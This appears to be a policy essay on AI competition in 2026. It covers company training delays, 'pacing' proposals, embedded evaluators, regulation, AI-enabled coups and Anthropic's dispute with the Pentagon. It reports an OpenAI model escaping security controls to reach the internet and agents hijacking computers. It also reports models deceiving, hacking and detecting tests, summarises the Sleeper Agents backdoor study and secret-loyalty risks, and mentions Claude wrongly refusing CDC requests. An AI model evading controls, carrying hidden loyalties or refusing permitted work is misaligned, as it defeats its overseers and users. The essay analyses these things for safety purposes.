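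OpenAI said in April 2025 that it was improving its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests fast enough for this schedule. Experts would still run slower, deeper tests to check that the automated ones measured the right things. Competition is one likely reason for the more frequent releases, but OpenAI attributed them to technical progress. Automated tests may also be better at detecting known dangers than new ones, for the same reason that Anthropic's automated researchers needed good benchmarks.

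Anthropic's release of Mythos is a clear case of a company taking longer than it had to. Dario Amodei says the company had models of this class in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. In the meantime, it gave access only to selected partners so that they could fix weaknesses in their software. In a reply to a critic, reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei says the company probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result.

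### Are safety teams shrinking?

*Have we already lost?* says that OpenAI's Preparedness team has lost a fair number of people, as other safety teams there did before it. It also says that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had plausibly violated its own safety policy by early 2026. It gives no figures for either claim and doesn't show that competition was the cause. Some people left OpenAI for Anthropic, which hurt OpenAI's safety work but may have helped Anthropic's. A resignation over safety can still be a useful warning, because staff see decisions that outsiders don't.

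According to the same series, many safety teams have also grown. The best recent figures are from Anthropic. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that by December 2026 the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others. Many of the first group came from teams that train new models, so Anthropic gave up some speed. The company also said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. That is an impressive number, but it also suggests that Anthropic had left a lot of work undone while it was growing quickly.

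Outside assessments are mixed. Mowshowitz notes that METR questioned the methods behind Anthropic's risk report but agreed that the risk was low. Such reviews and rankings can show which companies are more careful than others. Showing that competition makes them less careful would require following the same companies over time to see whether their standards fell as their rivals got closer. Anthropic's policy weakened as the race tightened, but its spending on safety seems to have risen.

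### What does a delay cost?

In December 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted better security and alignment first. According to Mathur, Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If the nearest rival is three months behind, a six-week delay gives up almost half the lead.

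Amodei also thinks American models are generally six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, a much bigger gap than the two to three months Asia Society estimates. If he is right, a short delay would mainly help other American companies, and he can't easily cite China as a reason to refuse one.

Anthropic had just sold shares to the public, so the announcement was also an early test of whether investors punish caution. They didn't seem to, as the shares were up 8% at $99, according to the Financial Times figures in HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026). One day's share price is weak evidence, since investors may have been reacting to other news or may have thought a six-week delay hardly mattered. A year's delay would be a much harder test. Still, the result doesn't support the claim that pressure from investors prevents a listed company from slowing down.

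Anthropic made an awkward announcement before its stock market listing. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, says the company revealed in November that it had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, criticised Anthropic at the time for racing towards AI that can build itself.

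Long-term spending may put more pressure on a company than its share price does. The critic Nathan Calvin listed nine things Anthropic had done that seemed inconsistent with its warnings. They included deals for $500 billion of computing power, an in-house chip design team, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business decisions made before he called for pacing. That may be true, but a company with such large bills needs its revenue to keep growing quickly, and each delay makes the bills harder to pay.

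Customers can encourage companies to loosen their safety measures or to strengthen them. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons also block a lot of legitimate biology, and Amodei says competitors win customers by advertising that theirs are more permissive. Much as in the race models, the stricter company loses business to the looser one. So far Anthropic has kept its filters strict. On the other hand, Williams and colleagues think that companies known for safety may earn a "trust premium", which attracts customers, business partners and skilled staff. Businesses will pay for a model that doesn't delete their files, but it is less clear that they will pay to reduce the risk of a pandemic, since most of the benefit would go to other people.

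### Do companies copy one another's safeguards?

AI companies have copied some safety measures from their rivals. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within a few months of its own, and that some companies now use similar filters against biological weapons. Laws in California, New York and the European Union also require companies to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account. *Have we already lost?* judges that the copies were mostly weaker than the original, though even a weaker policy is more than most of these companies had before.

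Safeguards that take little money or effort probably spread most easily. Version 3.0 reflects this, since Anthropic promises a serious effort to match any important safeguard a competitor has introduced, provided it would take no more effort or money than it took the competitor. It doesn't promise to delay a model to do so. Technical progress can reduce the money or effort a safeguard requires. In October 2026, almost three months early, Anthropic met its goal of building an internal system that could outperform the hundreds of outsiders it pays to find ways around its biological filters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes the system as largely automated. Other companies could build something similar without losing much time.

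The burden of a pause doesn't shrink in this way, because the burden is the lost time itself. A pause is therefore the precaution that companies are most likely to abandon under competition, and the one that Anthropic stopped promising.

### Does a careful company have to be at the frontier?

Amodei answers most of Calvin's criticism by arguing that Anthropic can only improve the industry's standards if it is one of the leading companies. Competitors have little reason to copy a company that is losing, and governments may not listen to it. He says he has repeatedly learned that the race to the top works far better when the company leading it is at the frontier. There is also a technical reason to be at the frontier. As a commenter on *Have we already lost?* pointed out, many of the most worrying kinds of behaviour don't appear in small models, so researchers without access to the best models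 are at a serious disadvantage.

The main objection is that another strong competitor usually makes a race more dangerous, as the race models suggest. Anthropic's success has given OpenAI and Google a reason to hurry. Nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic, so it is very hard to tell whether its influence on other companies' safeguards outweighs its effect on their speed.

The argument is also too easy to use, because every company can claim to be more responsible than its rivals. If each of them has to stay at the frontier for safety's sake, none can slow down. According to Calvin's list, Anthropic commented after the White House accord with AI companies in September that "you can't do safety from second place". Taken literally, that would justify almost any risk that kept Anthropic in front. Amodei accepts that the company could have handled this better.

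A fairer test is whether Anthropic ever gives up part of its lead for safety. Amodei lists several decisions that he says were commercially costly, including delaying Mythos, using strict biological filters, supporting California's AI safety law and refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control. Mowshowitz accepts that these cost Anthropic a lot, though he thinks other considerations forced the decision in several cases. He thinks the company is a good bet if careful work with its current methods can solve the safety problem, but inadequate if the problem is harder.

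Holding back Mythos cost Anthropic sales, but it didn't necessarily slow the company's research, because a developer can keep using a model it hasn't released. The December delay is better evidence because it postponed training. But if competitors use the six weeks to catch up, Anthropic will have less of the influence that Amodei uses to justify staying at the frontier, and more reason to refuse the next delay.

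## Can the companies slow down together, or be made to?

A company that slows down alone gives its rivals time to catch up, so Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked for rules that would slow everyone down. No government has adopted such rules, and the companies haven't agreed on any among themselves. By early December 2026, they had only held back some of their own work, mostly for a few weeks at a time.

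### From pausing to pacing

In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, explains that they wanted to keep AI progress from becoming extremely fast. He quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety and compares a pause to braking a car. Eth takes pacing to mean only not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, unless the driver can switch it off. Another commenter liked the comparison but had no idea how to pace AI progress or how to measure the speed limit.

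Amodei (2026) took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which he saw as a warning to the whole industry. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents with the same faults but greater abilities could take over the internet by hijacking huge numbers of computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

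Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers have something to study, and he thinks one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good answer to the complaint that delay only postpones the danger, provided that companies use the time for safety research. The delay that Anthropic later announced was six weeks, far short of the one or two years he has in mind.

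Under Amodei's plan, every frontier company would first admit embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, and democracies would also seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk only wrote "Dario is right", and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that he didn't commit to any specific policy.

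### What have the companies actually stopped?

| When | What stopped | What carried on |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks, and its largest planned training run, until 28 August | Public products and other research |
| September | Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | Public products and work on weaker models |
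| 28 September | Release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Work on a successor, which came out on 17 November |
| November to January, or later | Pre-training of Anthropic's next model | Smaller experiments and use of existing models |
| After each new frontier model | Anthropic's use of that model to improve later ones, for 14 days | Safety and security work, and research with older models |

OpenAI acted after things had gone wrong. Its August pauses followed the Hugging Face attack. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the September pause came after an internal model got around security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI then halted GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had safety concerns. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 50 days later,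 so the halt didn't delay OpenAI's products for long.

Unlike OpenAI's pauses, the delay Amodei announced at Anthropic on 30 November didn't follow an incident. It applies to pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, when the model learns its basic abilities from huge amounts of data. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety by January. But smaller research projects are continuing, and Amodei acknowledges that they will make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

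The 14-day wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. After Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, its staff can't use the model for research on making later models more capable until the wait is over. The better the new model is, the more time they lose. If it would make research twice as fast as the old model does, the work they do in 14 days with the old model would take 7 days with the new one, so they lose 7 days. If it would make research only 10% faster, they lose a little over a day.

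The wait therefore slows progress more as self-improvement gets stronger, which fits Amodei's comparison with the control rods in a nuclear reactor. But 14 days is short compared with the 60 to 90 days he wants a law to start with. In the first example, a 90-day wait would cause a 45-day delay. Anthropic also decides for itself which models advance the frontier.

### How smart is too smart?

OpenAI made its own proposal later on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. The essay calls for limits on how intelligent superintelligence can become relative to people. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a developer would have to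 show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

To measure capability, OpenAI favours perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. If p is the probability that the model gives to each correct next token, then:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A model that always gives the correct token a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4. If it gives a one-in-two chance, its perplexity is 2, so lower is better. OpenAI has begun publishing its models' perplexity over time, although the figures could help its competitors.

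This gives outsiders a useful new way to track progress, but it would be a poor speed limit by itself. UA.News reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that companies calculate perplexity differently, making comparisons difficult. A developer can also use reinforcement learning to make a model much better at long tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were dangerous because they were persistent and worked together, and perplexity doesn't measure either trait. It also doesn't show how far a model has passed human intelligence, since models have predicted text better than people for years.

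OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. This is a sensible place to start, because investigators of the July attack relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning. But OpenAI hasn't said where the threshold would be or what would happen to a company that ignored it, and so far the proposal hasn't stopped OpenAI from doing anything. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

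### What can the embedded evaluators see?

Companies that promise to slow down together need a way to check on one another. OpenAI complains that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. Amodei thinks embedded evaluators could solve this problem and compares them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks.

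On 12 September Altman promised evaluators the same level of access as employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations that will carry out the first assessments:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Access and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they can interview and can withhold some material |
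| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities, but only for this run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site; only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access", mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers |

These terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation,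 so an employee with a serious concern might reasonably keep quiet.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's rules for publishing what it finds. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the missing material affects its conclusions. It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report OpenAI's refusal to confirm something. OpenAI could therefore keep the details of a problem secret, but it would be harder to hide that a problem might exist.

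The access is still valuable. Apollo will be able to study unreleased models, unfinished versions from different stages of training, and records of suspicious behaviour. Transluce will check whether OpenAI's tests catch deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire's role is less like an independent assessment, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to interview other employees.

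The most serious limit for pacing is that METR will examine only one training run. If OpenAI agreed to slow down, METR could report on that run but might not know whether the company had started another. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI admitted in a footnote to a narrower scope than METR had proposed. METR's earlier investigation of Anthropic, which used internal data and staff interviews, is closer to what a pacing agreement would need.

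Anthropic was the first to promise employee-like access, and Amodei says it has begun working with embedded evaluators. But Mowshowitz thinks neither company has fully kept its promise, partly because protecting trade secrets makes real access expensive and inconvenient. That difficulty is legitimate, since evaluators who move between companies could take valuable research ideas with them. But OpenAI didn't mention it in September, which makes it harder to accept as an excuse.

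### Why is a voluntary slowdown hard to keep?

An agreement to slow down is weaker if any strong competitor stays out. Suppose two leading companies are level and a third is four months behind. The leaders agree to a six-week delay, the third company keeps working, and the gap shrinks to two and a half months. After a second delay, the gap is one month. A third delay would put the outsider two weeks ahead, so the leaders would probably refuse it. Alberto thinks other companies will struggle to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. If he is right, an agreement between those two could last longer, but they would still have to trust each other.

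Competition law is another obstacle. Amodei says in his September essay that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. American law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit output or hold back products, even when they believe this serves the public. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding to protect public safety. A company can still slow down by itself and say so publicly, as Anthropic did. But if it promises to wait only as long as its rival waits, it may be breaking the law. Congress could create an exemption, or a regulator could impose the same limit on every company.

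Investors haven't punished Anthropic for its delay so far. Its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors can legally weigh its public mission against profit. Investors may put more pressure on companies that raised money by promising to move quickly. Musk's xAI, for instance, raised $20 billion to speed up its computing projects and AI development, according to Outlook India.

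### What could a law add?

A law could bind companies that would never volunteer, and it could give evaluators a right of access that doesn't depend on the company's consent. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a federal law with five parts, which UA.News describes in more detail:

1. Companies would assess a model's risks before training it, using it internally or releasing it, and would publicly report serious incidents.
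2. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models, and a regulator could block the release of a dangerous one.
3. Companies would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. Companies would have to wait before using a much more powerful new model to improve later ones, and a regulator could extend the wait.
5. The government would limit the pace of frontier development.

For the fifth part, a law could either limit the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable, or ban them from training or deploying models above a certain level of capability without matching safeguards. Amodei prefers the second option and would let a government agency choose the levels. Computing power is easier to measure, but a fixed limit would lose its effect as companies learned to do more with fewer chips. Limits on capability target the danger more directly, but they depend on tests, and models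 increasingly detect when they are being tested.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports most of the plan but doubts that the first two parts would be strong enough. A company that wanted to hide a problem could write a risk report that met every formal requirement but told readers very little. He points out that Anthropic already has one safety document for California's law and a separate policy of its own. Someone would have to decide whether a report was good enough and be able to act if it wasn't.

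Amodei calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he thinks companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz wants to know whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. If so, Amodei objects mainly to the difficulty of reaching an agreement; if not, his case depends much more on his belief that companies can make AI safe, which Mowshowitz says Amodei hasn't properly defended.

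### What do existing rules require?

The European Union's AI Act goes furthest. It requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to assess and reduce those risks, test the models against deliberate attacks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity, according to Business Standard. It also lets the European Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and, if necessary, restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Those powers could make an unsafe release expensive, but they wouldn't stop an American company from using the same model in its own research.

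California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Business Standard notes that neither law limits how quickly models can improve themselves.

Courts may add some pressure. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that he blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. If California wins, other companies will have a financial reason to be more careful. But a lawsuit comes after the harm has happened, and this one will take time to resolve.

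The main federal measure is a voluntary accord that nobody can enforce in court. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. AP reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for each company. OpenAI says its embedded assessments help meet its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but worries that OpenAI is using the accord to replace Altman's stronger promise.

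### Has Washington changed its mind?

Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, according to Alberto. He sounded somewhat more open after the midterm elections in early November, when he said in China that he wanted reasonable safety rules. But he could call almost any rule reasonable or unreasonable, so the change in tone may not mean much.

Congress may matter more. Lotz writes that the balance of power in Washington will soon shift and that calls for new restrictions on AI are growing. But Trump could veto a bill, and Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override him. A federal limit on the pace of AI development before 2029 would therefore probably require his agreement, or a disaster serious enough to turn many Republicans against him.

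Congress must also decide whether a federal law should override state laws. In 2025, some politicians tried to block state regulation of AI without replacing it with federal safety rules, and Amodei publicly opposed them. He now says a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. He also wants people to keep their existing right to sue AI companies, even those that have complied with the new law.

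### Would the rules protect the leaders?

Critics have long suspected Anthropic of wanting rules that would hurt its competitors. In 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused it of using fear to achieve regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. In October 2026 someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, which gave the critics a new argument. One of Anthropic's lobbyists promised to revise the draft, including the part about whether federal rules would override state ones. UA.News reports the economist Alex Tabarrok's reply to the critics, that real regulatory capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the argument over AI is public and most people distrust the industry.

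Some of the proposed rules would favour large companies. If audits, evaluators and better security cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with $500 million would spend 10%. Exempting companies that don't build frontier models would protect most small businesses. But it wouldn't help a new company trying to reach the frontier, which is the competitor the leaders have most reason to fear.

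Rules that slow AI development could hurt the leading company most. A ban on models above a certain capability would stop the leader first and let everyone else catch up. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would also delay the leader more than a company further behind. These rules would still protect incumbents from a newcomer that might otherwise win their customers by suddenly building something much better.

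Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Amodei runs the company that is winning the race. Karpf thinks people should take Amodei's warnings as a reason to stop trusting him with so much power. He argues from Anthropic's self-interest that the industry shouldn't regulate itself, whereas Sacks uses it to argue against regulation.

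Karpf's argument seems stronger, because leading companies that are too self-interested to write the rules are also too self-interested to be left without any. Congress could reduce the danger of capture by keeping state laws and the right to sue, paying the auditors from public funds, and barring regulators from jobs at the companies for several years after leaving government. Amodei has publicly supported keeping state laws and the right to sue. Whether Anthropic's lobbyists support both in the text of a bill will be better evidence of the company's motives than his essays are.

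## Could AI help a democratic government escape its limits?

Most proposals for slowing AI down would give governments more power over it. But an elected government could use AI to escape democratic limits. A president who wants to jail opponents or ignore an election result needs police officers, soldiers, prosecutors and clerks, and any of them can refuse, resign or tell a journalist. If AI did their jobs, that check would disappear.

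South Korea showed in December 2024 how much it can matter when soldiers don't carry out an order. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Commanders later testified that he had ordered them to drag the legislators out, but they didn't. Less than three hours after the declaration, 190 legislators had entered the building and voted unanimously to end martial law. Armed drones that obeyed only the president might have kept the legislators out.

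Suppose that a plot needs n people, and that each has a 2% chance of refusing or leaking, independently of the others. The chance that everyone cooperates and keeps quiet is 0.98ⁿ:

| People needed | Chance that nobody refuses or leaks |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.004% |
| 50 | 36% |
| 5 | 90% |

These figures are only illustrative, because real plotters choose loyal people and one refusal can encourage others. But needing fewer people helps a plot far more than finding people who are more loyal. With 500 people, halving each person's chance of refusing would raise the plot's chance of success to only 0.7%.

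Copies of an AI model don't make independent decisions, so if one copy is willing to help with an illegal order, the others probably are too. Whoever trains and instructs the model would then decide in advance whether such orders are obeyed, a decision that thousands of people used to make for themselves.

*AI-enabled coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the research group Forethought, describes three ways advanced AI could let a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI that obeys only them. Someone at an AI company could build systems that are secretly loyal to one person. Or a few people could be the only ones with access to superhuman abilities in hacking, weapons design or strategy. All three would require AI much more capable than today's. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*,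 Barak also considers a slower slide into authoritarian rule, in which AI weakens the checks on a government that came to power legally. Some of the AI tools that could be used to weaken those checks already exist.

### Surveillance and de-anonymisation

Governments can collect far more information about people than officials have time to read. American agencies, for example, can buy phone location records from commercial brokers, often without the warrant they would need to demand similar records from a phone company. The volume of information has given people some protection because a human analyst can follow only a few people at once, but AI can read all of it.

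AI can also help work out who wrote something. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) tested whether language models could infer personal details such as location, age and income from the comments of 520 Reddit users. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of having people do the same work. Such details don't identify anyone by themselves, but a few together can narrow the search a lot. If the writer lives in a city of a million, for example, knowing their sex, year of birth (shared by about 1 person in 60) and occupation (shared by 1 in 500, say) leaves around 17 candidates. Current models are also far more capable than GPT-4.

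The best evidence that surveillance technology helps governments keep political control comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman compared almost 3 million Chinese government contracts with news records of more than 9,000 episodes of unrest. Local governments bought more facial-recognition technology in the quarter after unrest in their area. To test whether the technology reduced unrest, the economists used the weather, which affects how much people protest. Good weather for protests increased unrest less in places that had already bought a lot of the technology. This is indirect evidence, because those places may have differed in other ways, such as how they policed protests.

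*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2021) compared Chinese counties before and after they adopted digital surveillance systems. Afterwards, the counties spent more on public security and less on public goods, and arrested more political activists. Xu argues that a government that doesn't know who its opponents are has to keep the whole population fairly content. Once it can identify them, it can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

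Both studies are evidence that a government that has already escaped its limits can use surveillance to make its position more secure. They cannot show that cameras would turn a democracy into a dictatorship, because China had no competitive elections to lose.

### Automated enforcement against opponents

Barak describes AI systems working for the IRS, the American tax agency, as a "country of IRS agents in a datacenter". They would never leak, blow the whistle or resign if told to go after a government's political opponents. They wouldn't have to invent crimes, because tax law is so complicated that a thorough audit of almost any wealthy person or organisation might find a mistake. Most people escape such audits because the agency has few auditors, and because a human auditor might notice that every target had donated to the same party.

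Courts would find selective enforcement hard to stop, since each case could be legally sound. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1996 that defendants who allege selective prosecution need some evidence that the government spared similar people before they can demand its files. In a campaign of selective audits, that evidence would be in the full list of audits. If the tax agency audited 1% of taxpayers, it would probably audit about 2 of the opposition's 200 largest donors by chance. If it audited 30 of them, the higher audit rates of rich people probably wouldn't explain the difference. But a donor who received an audit letter couldn't make this comparison without the full list.

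Automation can make enforcement fairer too. An AI auditor with published instructions might treat people more equally than a human auditor with political opinions, and it would leave records that an inspector could check. The danger is greatest when the same people write the instructions and control the records.

### Secret loyalties

The second danger in *AI-enabled coups* is secret loyalty, which doesn't require anyone to replace the government openly. A senior person at an AI company could train a model to serve them in secret, and the model could pass that loyalty on to the successors it helped build. The government would then buy those successors, test them, find nothing wrong and give them access to weapons or police systems.

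Experiments suggest that current methods might miss a loyalty like this. Hubinger and colleagues, in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to add weaknesses when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. Training a model on examples that set off the behaviour sometimes taught the model to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

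In a more encouraging experiment, Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a secret goal and didn't tell them what it was (*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, 2025). The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all found the goal. The fourth team failed, because it could only use the model as a customer would. A government that buys a model without access to its weights and training data would be in the same position. Even with that access, testers might miss a loyalty that a skilled insider had designed to escape detection.

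### An executive that moves faster than its overseers

Barak's last route could happen without a plot. He argues that the US executive has adopted AI much faster than Congress and the courts, so it may soon act too fast for either to keep up. An agency could use AI to draft rules, make thousands of high-stakes decisions a day and defend them in court, while judges still read every filing themselves.

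Access to AI is probably not the main obstacle for Congress and the courts. In August 2025, the government announced an agreement to offer Claude to all three branches. But courts have to wait for someone to sue, then hear both sides, and Congress has to find a majority. These procedures are slow partly because they protect people, so judges and legislators can't simply hand the work to AI to keep up. They can use AI to search records, check an agency's claims and notice patterns across cases. Barak says many people in government, universities and the media know little about what AI can already do, so even this is unlikely to happen soon.

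### Anthropic and the Defense Department

A dispute in 2026 tested whether a company can refuse to supply AI for uses it considers dangerous. The facts below come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025, the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the department banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The company had no technical way to enforce these bans and couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do.

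That autumn, the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing laws weren't written to address. He also offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that his concerns were understandable but that no supplier would have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he threatened to declare the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats contradict each other, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

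Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it didn't help with the transition. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even for work unrelated to defence. The Treasury and other agencies stopped using Claude within days.

The department's justification was a four-page memo that Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote after both announcements. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war, that the company wanted an approval role in military operations, and that it had become more hostile in the press. He later explained that the claim about an approval role referred to a December 2025 meeting where, according to him, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for permission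 to make an exception to either ban. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei had already assured the department that the company did not object to that use.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a fair chance to respond first. She found that Anthropic had no way to reach or change a model once the department had installed it, and that officials hadn't behaved as if they feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract, and the government later discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. Lin permanently blocked the designation, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk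 Designation Is Illegal*.

But Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Lin's ruling covered only one. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law depends on what the company does, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, so the department could reasonably fear that it would build in more. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate an installed model. The majority relied instead on the company's control over training and possible updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't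 treat a contractor's "honest and upfront" restrictions as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The department can therefore remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but the ruling doesn't bar other agencies from using it. Anthropic has asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In late November, Morse expected the full court to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

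### Who should set the limits?

The administration's defenders make a serious democratic argument. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* says decisions about war should stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. It adds that any supplier able to withhold or alter vital technology creates a risk, even if it intends no sabotage. Nobody elected Amodei, and a commander can't rely on a model that may refuse an order. A milder version of this problem arose in 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention before Anthropic and its partners fixed it.

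The timing strengthens the argument, because the military was in an active conflict when the appeals court refused to suspend the designation in April. The court weighed a fairly contained financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military gets AI during that conflict, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Barak also supports part of the principle, writing that the democratic process, not AI companies, should decide how governments use AI.

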